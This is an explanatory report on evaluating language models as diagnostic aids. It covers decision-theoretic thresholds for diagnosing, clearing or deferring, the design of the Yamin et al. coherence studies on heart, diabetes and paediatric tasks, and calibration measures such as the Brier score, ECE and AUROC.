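# Language models as diagnostic aids: testing whether their probabilities, decisions and deferrals to clinicians fit together

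## What a diagnostic decision consists of: probability, costs and the choice to defer

People increasingly use large language models to help with decisions that have serious consequences, including medical diagnosis. Researchers studying how these models handle uncertainty have mostly asked whether their probabilities are right. A diagnostic decision also requires weighing how bad each possible mistake would be and choosing an action, which may be to make no diagnosis and pass the case to someone better placed to decide. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, specifies exactly how the probability, the severity of the mistakes and the action should fit together, which makes it possible to test whether a model's outputs do.

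Suppose a 58-year-old woman has an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and it shows an abnormality that often accompanies structural heart disease, meaning defects of the heart's valves, walls or chambers. The ECG can only raise suspicion of the disease, so confirming it requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Someone enters her findings into a language model and asks how likely the disease is, and the model returns 30%. If asked instead whether she has the disease, the model recommends a diagnosis, yes or no. If the question allows it, the model may also decline to diagnose and defer to a cardiologist.

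In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models questions of this kind, requesting the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. They point out that the probability a model gives when asked may be unrelated to its other outputs, so whether they are connected has to be tested.

In this report, a model's stated probability is the number it gives when asked how likely a condition is. Research papers call this the elicited belief. Deferral is the model's choice to leave a case to a clinician instead of making a diagnosis. Abstention is broader and includes any refusal to answer, whether or not someone else takes over the case.

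### The rule for two actions

Suppose first that the model must either diagnose the disease or clear the patient. Two mistakes are possible. Diagnosing a healthy patient is a false alarm (a false positive), with cost c_FP, and clearing an ill patient is a missed disease (a false negative), with cost c_FN. Write p for the probability that she is ill. A diagnosis is a mistake only if she is well, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected loss, the average cost over many patients like her, is (1 − p) × c_FP. Clearing her is a mistake only if she is ill, so its expected loss is p × c_FN. Diagnosis is the better action when

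(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, that is, when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, the probability at which the better action changes. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to any choice between acting and holding back. In its test problems, the threshold ranges from 9.1%, where a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, to 90.9%, where a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss.

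If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed disease a loss of 4, the threshold for diagnosis is 1/5, or 20%. For the woman at 30%, diagnosis has an expected loss of 0.7 and clearing her has one of 1.2, so the model should diagnose, even though she is more likely to be well than ill. The diagnosis here is an action, such as treating her as a heart patient until the scan, rather than a claim about what is probably true. A model that cleared her because 30% is less than half would be treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

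The threshold depends only on the ratios between costs, so multiplying every cost by ten leaves it unchanged. This is why studies report cost ratios, with the false alarm as the unit. The formula gives correct decisions a cost of zero, even though a correctly diagnosed patient still faces drugs and perhaps surgery, because each cost measures how much worse an action is than the best action available for a patient in that state. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues make the same conversion when a problem is given to the model as rewards instead of losses, and the threshold stays the same. The formula gives no threshold if a cost is missing, so if nobody has stated or implied how bad a false alarm is, no stated probability short of certainty can justify a diagnosis.

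### Adding deferral

Now let the model hand the case over. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, treat deferral as a third action with a fixed cost of its own, c_defer, which the model incurs whether the patient turns out to be ill or well. The rule stays the same: compute the expected loss of each action and take the smallest. Clearing the patient beats deferral when p × c_FN is less than c_defer, and diagnosing her beats deferral when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than c_defer. One threshold has become two:

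- clear the patient if p is below c_defer / c_FN;
- diagnose if p is above 1 − c_defer / c_FP;
- defer if p lies between them.

If deferring costs 0.5, half as much as a false alarm, the model should clear patients whose probability is below 12.5%, diagnose those above 50% and defer the rest. The woman at 30% now goes to the cardiologist, because deferring costs 0.5 and diagnosing her has an expected cost of 0.7. The decision differs from the one in the two-action problem even though her heart, her ECG and the probability are the same.

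Deferral is not always worthwhile. With a false alarm costing 1 and a missed disease costing 4, diagnosis and clearance have the same expected loss, 0.8, when the probability of disease is 20%. This is the highest expected loss for a model that always picks the better of those two actions, so deferral is never the best action if it costs more than 0.8. In general, the limit is c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN). The table shows how the band of deferred cases widens as the cost of deferral falls and the other two costs stay the same.

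| Cost of deferral | Clear below | Diagnose above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20% | 20% (no deferral) |
| 0.7 | 17.5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 1.25% | 95% |

At a deferral cost of 0.05, the model answers only when the probability of disease is below 1.25% or above 95%. A single ECG seldom justifies a probability that extreme, so the model defers almost every case. It may be following the rule perfectly, but few hospitals would accept so low a deferral cost for their clinicians' time. Some of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested deferred so often that the deferral cost that best fitted their choices was close to zero.

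A fixed cost of deferral is a simplification. The cost has to cover the clinician's time, the delay and any mistakes the clinician makes, and delay probably hurts ill patients more than healthy ones. Suppose deferral costs 0.4 for a healthy patient and 1 for an ill one. The model should then clear patients whose probability of illness is below about 12% and diagnose those above 37.5%. The lower threshold hardly changes, but the model now immediately diagnoses many patients it would have referred to the cardiologist under the fixed cost. Anyone setting a deferral cost for a real clinic should consider who bears it.

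### Earlier versions in engineering and medicine

Both the thresholds and the third action predate language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents. He set out the theory in two papers, published in 1957 and 1970 and reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The machine in the 1957 paper can either identify a printed character as one of the possible characters or reject it. Each combination of true character and decision has its own cost, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Chow proved that the best possible machine computes the expected cost of every decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost.

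The 1970 paper treats the simpler case in which all errors cost the same. An error costs W_e, a rejection W_r and a correct reading W_c. The machine should reject whenever its highest probability for any character falls below 1 − t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c). With only two classes, the higher probability is always at least one half, so the machine never rejects if t exceeds one half. (The limit given above for deferral is also one half when both errors cost 1.) Rejected characters went to "manual inspection", so Chow's rejection is a deferral in the sense used here. Later work on machine classification uses the term "reject option", and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based version to the 1970 paper.

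Chow also showed that the error rate under this rule never exceeds t, and that one can calculate it from the rejection rates at different values of t, without checking any readings against the truth. A case on the edge of rejection has a probability t of being an error, so lowering t slightly removes about t errors for each newly rejected case. In medicine, this would give an error rate without any follow-up of patients, but only if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

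In the heart example, the costs alone are enough to make the thresholds differ. Clearing the patient requires 87.5% confidence that she is well, while a diagnosis requires only 50% confidence that she is ill. If a hospital told a model to defer whenever it was less than 80% sure, the model would clear a patient with a 15% probability of illness and send one with a 70% probability to the cardiologist. Deferring would have a lower expected cost for the first patient, and diagnosing would have a lower expected cost for the second.

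Pauker and Kassirer (1980) independently developed a similar scheme for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. They considered a physician who can withhold treatment, treat, or order a test first, and they derived two threshold probabilities of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the physician should withhold treatment without testing. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the physician should treat without testing. Between the two, the physician should order the test and use the result to decide whether to treat. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

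Testing, like deferral, is the best choice in a middle range of probabilities, where it makes sense to postpone the decision, but it works differently. A test is worth doing only if some result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. If that threshold is 20%, a test that would move the woman from 30% to either 90% or 25% would not change the decision to treat her. Referring a case to a cardiologist is often more like ordering a test than rejecting a smudged numeral, because the cardiologist will examine the patient and learn something.

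The costs also depend on what happens after the diagnosis. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends Pauker and Kassirer's analysis to include the risk that treatment fails. If treatment helped only half of the patients who need it, missing the disease would cost 2 on average instead of 4. The two-action threshold would then rise from 20% to 33%, and the woman at 30% would fall below it instead of above it.

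### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

Three standards apply to a model that gives probabilities and recommendations. Accuracy is the share of its diagnoses that are correct. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the condition occurs, so about 30 in 100 of the patients it gives a 30% probability should turn out to be ill. Coherence is how well the model's outputs agree with one another, whether or not they are accurate. Some small invented cases, all with the costs of 1, 4 and 0.5, show that any one of these standards can fail while the other two hold.

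Suppose 60 of 100 patients with suspicious ECGs have structural heart disease. A model assigns each patient a 60% probability of having the disease and diagnoses them all with it. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and its decisions follow from them because 60% is above the upper threshold of 50%. But it misdiagnoses 40 patients because it cannot distinguish those who have the disease from those who don't.

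A second model gives 60% to every ill patient and 10% to every healthy one, diagnosing the former and clearing the latter. Every decision is correct, and each is the right action for the probability given. But the probabilities are badly calibrated, since they should be 100% and 0%. This causes no visible harm until someone uses them for another purpose, such as deciding who can wait longest for a scan, or until the costs change. At a deferral cost of 0.05, the model would defer every patient, even though its probabilities completely separate the ill from the healthy.

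A model can be accurate and calibrated but still incoherent. If it gives 100 patients a 30% probability of illness, and 30 of them are ill, it could diagnose exactly those 30 and clear the other 70. Its diagnoses would all be correct and its probabilities calibrated, but patients with the same stated probability would have received opposite recommendations, when the rule would have sent them all to the cardiologist. The model's decisions would have depended on information, perhaps a detail of the ECG trace, that its stated probabilities didn't reflect.

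Forcing this last model to act on its stated probability would make it defer all 100 patients, for a total loss of 50, whereas its actual choices incur no loss. It would be better to correct the probability, which leaves out something that evidently affects the decision. Incoherence is thus a fault in what the model reports about a case, and may or may not be a fault in what it does. A coherent model can also be consistently wrong. If it gives a probability of 10% to patients whose real risk is 25%, it will clear them, as the rule requires at 10%, for a true expected loss of 1 per patient, compared with 0.5 for deferral.

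Accurate recommendations are what keep patients safe, but coherence also matters to clinicians because the stated probability is usually the only reason given for a recommendation. It explains the recommendation only if the recommendation depends on it. Suppose a model recommends clearing a patient and gives a 5% risk. The cardiologist knows of a family history that was not in the model's input, and puts the risk nearer 15%. If the recommendation depends on the probability, the cardiologist can correct the recommendation too, because 15% is above the 12.5% threshold and the patient should therefore stay under the cardiologist's care. If the recommendation came from something else, correcting the probability does not tell the cardiologist what the model would have recommended with the family history included.

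Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating each question as a burden on the patient. Better probabilities would fix only the first problem. A developer can tell which problem the assistant has only if the probability it states is the one that determines its behaviour.

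A model's stated probability can also shift when it is told the costs of each error, even though the evidence about the patient is the same. For example, a model might put a patient's risk at 10% when asked only for a probability, but at 25% when told that a missed disease costs four times as much as a false alarm and that it must either diagnose or clear the patient. It then diagnoses, which is consistent with its new estimate because the threshold is 20%. But the high cost of a miss has counted twice, once in lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% and again in raising the probability. A clinician who saw only the second answer could not tell that the first estimate was 10%. Yamin and colleagues therefore measure shifts in the stated probability separately from actions that contradict it, and they found both faults in small models of the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families.

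## Building the test cases and asking the questions

To test whether a model's stated probabilities and actions fit together, a researcher needs cases with known diagnoses and a way to obtain both outputs without letting one influence the other. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set this up for four medical questions in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, the February version of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The questions are whether an adult has structural heart disease, whether an adult has diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child has a fever, and whether a crying infant has colic. The heart and diabetes cases come from real records, while the fever and crying cases are simulated patients generated by probability networks that an expert in paediatric medicine built.

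### Where the cases come from

The heart cases come from *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026), a dataset of 100,000 ECGs recorded at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, each matched to an echocardiogram. The patients were adults who had both tests within a year of each other between 2008 and 2022. A patient counts as having structural heart disease if the echocardiogram shows at least one of 11 findings, such as a moderately narrowed aortic valve, a heart wall at least 1.3 cm thick, or an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) of 45% or less. Anyone repeating the heart task must register and sign a data use agreement to access the data.

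Doctors presumably had a reason to order those scans, and disease is common among the patients. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 43.3% of EchoNext's 36,286 patients. The text given to the language model describes only "a patient" and doesn't mention that a doctor ordered a scan, so the model has no indication that disease is this common. A model that assumes a lower rate, which would be sensible for most people who have an ECG, will appear to underestimate risk.

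The diabetes cases come from a telephone survey of US residents by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It covers 21 facts about each person, including age, income, weight, blood pressure, smoking, diet and self-rated health. Respondents count as diabetic if a doctor has told them they have diabetes or prediabetes. People with undiagnosed diabetes therefore count as healthy, and a model that correctly allows for them will give probabilities that look too high. Yamin and colleagues also mention glucose levels, but glucose is not in their list of variables. This discrepancy matters because a high glucose reading would nearly settle the diagnosis.

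A probability network, or Bayesian network, is a diagram with a circle for each fact about a patient and arrows between facts that directly affect each other's probabilities. Each circle has a table of probabilities, with a row for each combination of values of the facts that point to it. In an invented example, arrows run from infection to fever and from infection to lethargy. An expert estimates that 20% of children at the clinic have an infection. Of the infected children, 70% have a fever and 50% are lethargic. Of the uninfected children, 10% have a fever and 10% are lethargic. Before anyone examines a child, the probability of fever is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%. If the child is lethargic, the probability of infection rises from 20% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or about 56%, which raises the probability of fever to about 43%. Software does the same calculation for larger networks, whichever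 facts are known.

An expert can fill in these tables from experience, without a database of patients. The true probability is then known exactly for every simulated child, but it is only as realistic as the expert's estimates. The fever network includes symptoms such as jaundice and lethargy. The crying network includes causes such as colic and gas pain, and signs such as a swollen abdomen. Fever is an odd choice for a diagnostic test because the question defines it as a temperature of at least 99°F by mouth or 100°F rectally, which can be checked with a thermometer.

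Nobody outside the team can check the paediatric results without the networks. In February, the researchers expected to have permission to release them by the final version of the paper. In the May follow-up, Yamin and colleagues said the release was still pending because of data governance restrictions, and it is unclear whether they have released them since.

### From a record to a text and a reference probability

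Yamin and colleagues reduce each record to a few categories and join stock phrases for them into a sentence. In the heart task, age is grouped as under 50, 50–69, or 70 and over. Four yes-or-no facts describe the ECG: whether the QRS duration is prolonged (the electrical signal spreads slowly through the main pumping chambers), whether the corrected QT interval is prolonged (the chambers are slow to reset), whether the ST–T part of the trace is abnormal, and whether the trace suggests a thickened left ventricle. The other categories are sex, care setting, and race or ethnicity. Elias and Finer describe no columns for ST–T abnormality or ventricular thickening, and the heart appendix doesn't explain how Yamin's team obtained these two facts.

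The reference probability is the best available estimate of the true probability that a patient who fits the description has the disease. If 420 records match a description and 126 of those patients have the disease, the reference probability is 30%. This only works with coarse categories, because few patients share an exact age, heart rate and QRS duration, but hundreds may share an age band and a normal QRS duration.

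In the February study, the researchers excluded any combination of facts shared by fewer than 100 patients. In a group of 100 with a true risk of 30%, chance alone could easily produce an observed share from 21% to 39%. The main text of the May study gives a minimum of 300, which narrows the range to about 25% to 35%, although its appendix still gives 100. The uncertainty in the heart data may be larger, because EchoNext has nearly three ECGs per patient on average, so a group of 100 records may contain far fewer than 100 people.

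The minimum of 100 records also removes unusual patients. The eight demographic and ECG facts can combine in 2,304 ways, with an average of 43 records each, so more than half of the full combinations must have fewer than 100. A usable description can therefore often mention only some of the facts, and the test leaves out the rarest patients, about whom a clinician might most want advice. Even in a large group, the reference probability applies to the group as a whole rather than to any one patient. A group with a 30% risk may include people whose ECG traces would put their risk at 5% or 80%, but a model given only the description can do no better than answer 30% for all of them.

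The February paper describes the calculation of the reference probability in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of ill patients in a group, while in the appendix it comes from a probability network fitted to the data. The two methods can give different answers. The heart network has 20 circles and 121 arrows. The arrows lead from the demographic facts to the ECG facts, from both to the 11 scan findings, and from the findings to the diagnosis. No arrow connects one scan finding to another, so the network treats the findings as unrelated among patients with the same demographic and ECG facts.

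The findings often occur together. For example, raised pressure in the lung arteries and a fast leak through the tricuspid valve count as two findings, but cardiologists estimate the pressure from the speed of the leak. If the 11 findings were independent, the rates Otabor and colleagues list for EchoNext would imply that about 60% of patients have at least one. The actual figure is 43.3%. The network's error should be smaller than this gap, because the demographic and ECG facts account for some of the overlap, but it would still tend to make the reference probabilities too high. Anyone repeating the test should count patients directly wherever the group is large enough.

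Some of the heart texts may also reveal the diagnosis, because the 11 scan findings are among the facts a description can include. One example in the appendix describes an emergency department patient with an ejection fraction of 45% or less. That counts as structural heart disease under EchoNext's definition, so the correct probability is 100%. Yamin and colleagues do not report how many of their heart cases include a scan finding. A new test should exclude these cases, since a clinician who already has the scan result doesn't need a probability based on the ECG.

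### Choosing the sample and the models

For each task, the researchers drew 200 cases and put each one to the model five times, giving 1,000 rows of data per model. In the heart task, they divided the range of reference probabilities from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bands and drew about the same number of cases from each. A random sample might have contained very few patients with a probability near 10% or 90%, where the decision threshold lies if one mistake is much worse than the other. But the even spread also means that about half the patients in the sample are ill, regardless of how common the disease is in a clinic, so a model's accuracy or deferral rate on these cases doesn't predict how it would perform in a hospital.

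The repetitions are necessary because a language model's answers are partly random. In the February study, a model's probabilities for the same case had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Without repetition, a researcher couldn't tell whether a mismatch between a model's probability and its action was consistent or due to chance. But the 1,000 rows describe only 200 cases, so treating every row as a new patient would overstate the precision of the results. When Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict outcomes from these data, they kept all five repetitions of a case together so that no case appeared in both the training and the test data.

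They tested four configurations:

- GPT-5 from OpenAI, set to high reasoning, so that it works through a problem at length before answering;
- GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning;
- DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters;
- Llama 4 Scout from Meta, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time.

Comparing the two GPT-5 settings helps to show what extra reasoning contributes. The May study used the same four configurations, so neither study covers the models in use in late 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has rerun the tasks on those. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since the researchers spent roughly $10,000 on model access and analysed the data on an ordinary computer.

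### Asking for a probability and an action

Yamin and colleagues obtain the stated probability by describing the patient in one sentence and asking, for example, "What is the probability that they have moderate or greater structural heart disease?" The model must reply with exactly two lines, giving a number between 0 and 1 for "No" on one and for "Yes" on the other. The prompt shows an example reply with 0.50 on both lines. This could pull an uncertain model towards 50%, so a careful tester would try other numbers.

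Asking for the action in a separate conversation keeps the model from seeing the probability it gave. In experiments with people, stating a probability can change the choice that follows, and the experimenter can't make a participant forget the question. If a model answered both questions in the same conversation, it might pick an action to match the number it had just written. The result would show that the model can stay consistent within a conversation, but not whether the probability is related to how it normally decides.

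Asking for the probability and the action in separate conversations makes the link between them harder to measure. The third probability and the third action for a case come from unrelated conversations, so pairing them is arbitrary, and random variation in either one makes the link look weaker. A clinician may also ask for both in the same conversation, where the model could appear more coherent than it did in the test.

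The researchers ask the model for an action using two questions. The first is a yes-or-no question about whether it can decide if the patient is likely to have the condition. The second is, "If you had to make a decision, what would it be?" If the first answer is no, the researchers record a deferral, whatever the second answer. Otherwise they record the second answer as the model's diagnosis or clearance. The second question shows which decision the model would make even when it defers, which a single question with three options would not.

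The basic prompt doesn't specify how serious each possible mistake would be. Yamin and colleagues left this out because they wanted to know whether any assumption about the seriousness of the mistakes could explain a model's choices. Without this information, there is no decision threshold, so they can't judge a single action right or wrong and must look for patterns across many cases.

The wording of the action prompt makes those patterns hard to interpret in three ways. First, a "Yes" means that the patient is "likely" to have the disease, so a model that answers the question literally should say "Yes" only above 50%. It would answer "No" for the woman with a 30% risk, even if it would recommend treating her as a heart patient until the scan. An analyst who saw many such answers could wrongly conclude that the model treats a missed disease as no worse than a false alarm. A better question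 would name the action, for instance whether to start treatment before the scan.

The meaning of deferral also changes between prompts. The basic prompt asks whether the model can decide and mentions no one who would take over the case, so a "No" is closer to abstention than to a referral. In the May study, a prompt that states the costs describes deferring as saying "you're uncertain", while the prompts that ask the model to name its own costs describe it as "deferring to further testing". A model could reasonably assign different costs to admitting uncertainty and to ordering a scan.

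The prompts also differ in their examples of the answer format. In the basic prompt, the example answer to the first question is "No", meaning defer. When Yamin and colleagues supplied costs or a probability in the May study, they changed the example to "Yes". They found that models deferred less often when given a probability, but the new example might account for some of the drop. Using the same example in every prompt, or choosing it at random, would rule this out.

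### One case, from record to data

Suppose the EchoNext record of the 58-year-old woman lists her as an outpatient with a normal QRS duration, an abnormal ST–T segment, and a heart wall 1.4 cm thick on her echocardiogram. The wall thickness means she has structural heart disease. The researcher withholds the echocardiogram result and describes her as a female outpatient aged 50–69 with ST–T abnormalities. The researcher can leave out the QRS duration to keep the group of matching patients large. If 30% of the matching patients have the disease, her reference probability is 0.30.

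The researcher then asks for the probability in five conversations and for the action in another five. The table uses invented numbers to show what the answers might look like.

| Repetition | Stated probability | Able to decide? | Forced answer | Recorded action | Disease on scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | No | No | Defer | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | Yes | No | Clear | Yes |
| 3 | 0.40 | No | Yes | Defer | Yes |
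| 4 | 0.30 | No | No | Defer | Yes |
| 5 | 0.35 | Yes | No | Clear | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row because there is only one patient. In the third repetition, the model answered that it couldn't decide, so the researcher records a deferral, even though the model would diagnose the disease if it had to choose. The model clears an ill patient twice. This isn't necessarily poor judgement, because 70% of the patients who fit the description are healthy and the prompt didn't specify how bad a missed disease would be.

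### What the short descriptions leave out

EchoNext includes ten-second, 12-lead ECG traces, but the language models received at most four yes-or-no facts about them. The traces contain a lot of information about the heart. TechTarget reports that the original EchoNext model, which reads ECGs directly, identified 77% of structural heart problems in a sample of 3,200 ECGs, compared with 64% accuracy for cardiologists. Otabor and colleagues tested a smaller version that uses the trace together with age, sex and basic ECG measurements. Given one ill and one healthy patient at random, it gave the ill patient the higher score 82% of the time on EchoNext's own test data and 79% of the time at a hospital in Boston. The language models' results on the short descriptions therefore do not show how well they could use a full ECG.

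The descriptions also omit the free-text notes in which a doctor might record breathlessness, a heart murmur or the reason for ordering the ECG. In a clinic, asking about breathlessness might resolve the case without a referral, but here the model can't request more information and has to answer or defer. No clinician receives the deferred cases, so the test can't show whether deferring would have helped the patient.

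Reference probabilities require some of this simplification, because a detailed note rarely matches a hundred other patients. But testing whether a model's actions follow from its stated probabilities requires only those probabilities, the actions and the eventual diagnoses. A hospital could therefore run that part of the test on its own notes, using patients whose diagnoses it later confirmed, and could offer the model a referral to a specific clinic with a known waiting time. It couldn't compare each probability with a reference, but it could still check calibration.

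## Checking the probabilities themselves

A tester can examine a model's stated probabilities before looking at its recommendations. A calibration check compares the probabilities with what happened to the patients. A consistency check tests whether the probabilities given for the same patient together obey the rules of probability. This check doesn't require diagnoses, so a hospital can run it while patients' results are still pending.

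### The Brier score and the calibration curve

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Write p_i for the probability stated for patient i, and let y_i be 1 if that patient is ill and 0 if not. Then, for N patients,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)².

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. A patient given a 10% probability of illness adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors if she is well and 0.81 if she is ill, so confident mistakes are penalized most. A model gets its best expected score by outputting the true probability, so shifting that probability to appear more or less certain doesn't help.

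Suppose a model gives each of ten invented patients one of three probabilities, and four of the ten turn out to be ill.

| Stated probability | Patients | Ill | Share ill | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.72 |

The squared errors add up to 2.23, so the Brier score for the ten patients is 0.223. Answering 50% for everyone would score 0.25, but a fairer comparison is to answer with the share of patients who are ill. Here that is 40%, which would score 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so the model did only slightly better than a guess based on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, the same kind of guess would score below 0.05, and a model's score of 0.223 would be very bad.

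The calibration curve plots the share of ill patients against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the 10% group is above the diagonal, at 25%, and the point for the 80% group is below it, at 67%, so the model is overconfident at both ends. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of patients in each group. In this example it is (4 × 15 + 3 × 3.3 + 3 × 13.3) / 10, or 11 percentage points, usually written as 0.11.

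If the model's probabilities had been 25%, 33% and 67% instead, its Brier score would have been 0.208, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.015 of the original 0.223. The rest remains because the model can't separate ill patients from healthy ones well enough. Researchers measure that ability with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The model's AUROC is 0.69 before and after the correction, because the correction doesn't change how patients are ranked.

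Ten patients are far too few for a real test. Even if the true risk in the 10% group were exactly 10%, at least one of the four patients would be ill about 34% of the time. The mix of patients also affects the result. The evenly spread heart sample of Yamin and colleagues contains many high-risk patients, and the model will mistakenly give some of them low probabilities. A calibration curve drawn from that sample would therefore make the model's low probabilities look worse than they would be in a clinic with fewer such patients. A tester can correct for this by weighting each case by how common such cases are in the clinic.

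### What clinical tests have found

Rodman and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, compared GPT-4's estimates of the probability of disease before and after test results with those of clinicians. According to the summary in Gao, Myers and colleagues' *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 showed some promise of improving on clinicians' pre-test estimates for certain conditions but performed weakly overall. Clinicians often over- or underestimate these probabilities themselves, so they are a low standard for comparison.

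Gao's team adapted the GPT-4 prompt for two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, and used records of 660 patients at a US medical centre. Physicians who reviewed the charts had found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments into text and asked the models how likely each diagnosis was. The stated percentages had an average AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than chance. Their ECE reached 0.77 for heart failure. Because so few patients had the condition, an error that large means the models gave very high probabilities to patients who mostly didn't have it. A conventional machine-learning model trained on the same records had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.10.

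Two years later, *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) reported much better figures for GPT-5. The researchers used notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified hospital and intensive-care records, and cut each patient's notes at a random point before discharge. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or die, then read the later notes to determine the answers. The event happened in about a quarter of cases. The results below come from 500 questions not used in training.

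| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.795 |
| gpt-oss-120b, as released | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120b, after training | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.799 |
| Constant guess of 24.8% | 0.200 | – | – |

Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model, ranked patients fairly well, but its Brier score was no better than that of the constant guess because its miscalibration cancelled out the benefit of distinguishing between patients. Training fixed much of this. For each question, the model received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident errors severely.

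These are forecasts of events during a hospital stay, and a model that forecasts dialysis well may still be poor at judging whether a patient has heart disease now. Each admission supplied about ten questions, so the 500 questions probably come from only around 50 admissions, too few to tell whether GPT-5 or the trained model forecasts better. Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software to train the model.

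Good decisions don't guarantee good probabilities. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on public benchmark cases in September 2026. Each model gave probabilities for four recommendations, from self-care to urgent care, with reasoning switched off or at a minimum. The Brier score sums the squared errors on all four options, so lower is better and equal probabilities score 0.75. GPT Sol chose the best actions but scored 0.632. Jev, a model built to return probabilities, came fourth on actions but scored slightly better, at 0.610. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.793, worse than equal probabilities. The test had only 135 decision points from 62 cases, so the order of the leading models could easily change in a larger one.

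You et al. also scored a baseline that ignored the patient and used each of the four recommendations' frequency in a separate set of cases as its probability. Its ECE was 0.009, far better than any model's, because constant probabilities close to the true frequencies are almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.730, barely better than giving all four recommendations equal probability. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a model can tell patients apart.

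### Ways of getting a probability

Researchers commonly get a probability from a language model by asking it for a number, reading its probabilities for the next words, or repeating a question and measuring how often the answers agree. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study that applied all three methods to diagnosis, and warn that a model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy.

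Asking for a probability works with any model, but the question has to make clear which event the number refers to. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 prediction-market questions, requesting a yes-or-no answer and then the confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, although 60% of the questions resolved to "no". Its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, so it must have answered "no" often. It had probably reported confidence in its own answer, in which case its confident "no" answers were scored as confident predictions of "yes", even when they were correct. Nel interprets the model's ECE of 0.395 as severe overconfidence, but some of that error may come from this misunderstanding. Yamin and colleagues reduce the risk by requiring separate numbers for "No" and "Yes".

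The second method uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of one) as it writes. A researcher can ask "Does the patient have sepsis?", offer the answers A for yes and B for no, and read the probabilities of the two letters. If A has a 6% chance of coming next and B has 12%, rescaling them to add up to 100% gives sepsis a probability of 33%. For full diagnosis names, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each name before rescaling. A longer name usually has more tokens, and each one can lower the sum, so the result can depend on the name's spelling as well as the diagnosis's medical plausibility.

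Token probabilities describe how likely the model is to write a particular answer, and nothing in ordinary training ties them to how often patients have the disease. *ViSTA* (2026) gives this as the reason models without clinical training can produce extreme, badly calibrated probabilities from patient records. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the token probabilities instead barely varied, always falling between 0.323 and 0.337. Their ECE was about 0.07 for sepsis and at least 0.21 for heart failure. It was lower for sepsis only because a constant answer of about a third is closer to the 43% of patients who had sepsis than to the 11% who had heart failure.

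Gao's team got better results by feeding the models' internal representations of each patient into a separate classifier. For sepsis, the classifier ranked patients almost as well as one using the raw records. But it was trained on the diagnoses of other patients in the study, so this result doesn't show that the language model could have stated a good probability by itself.

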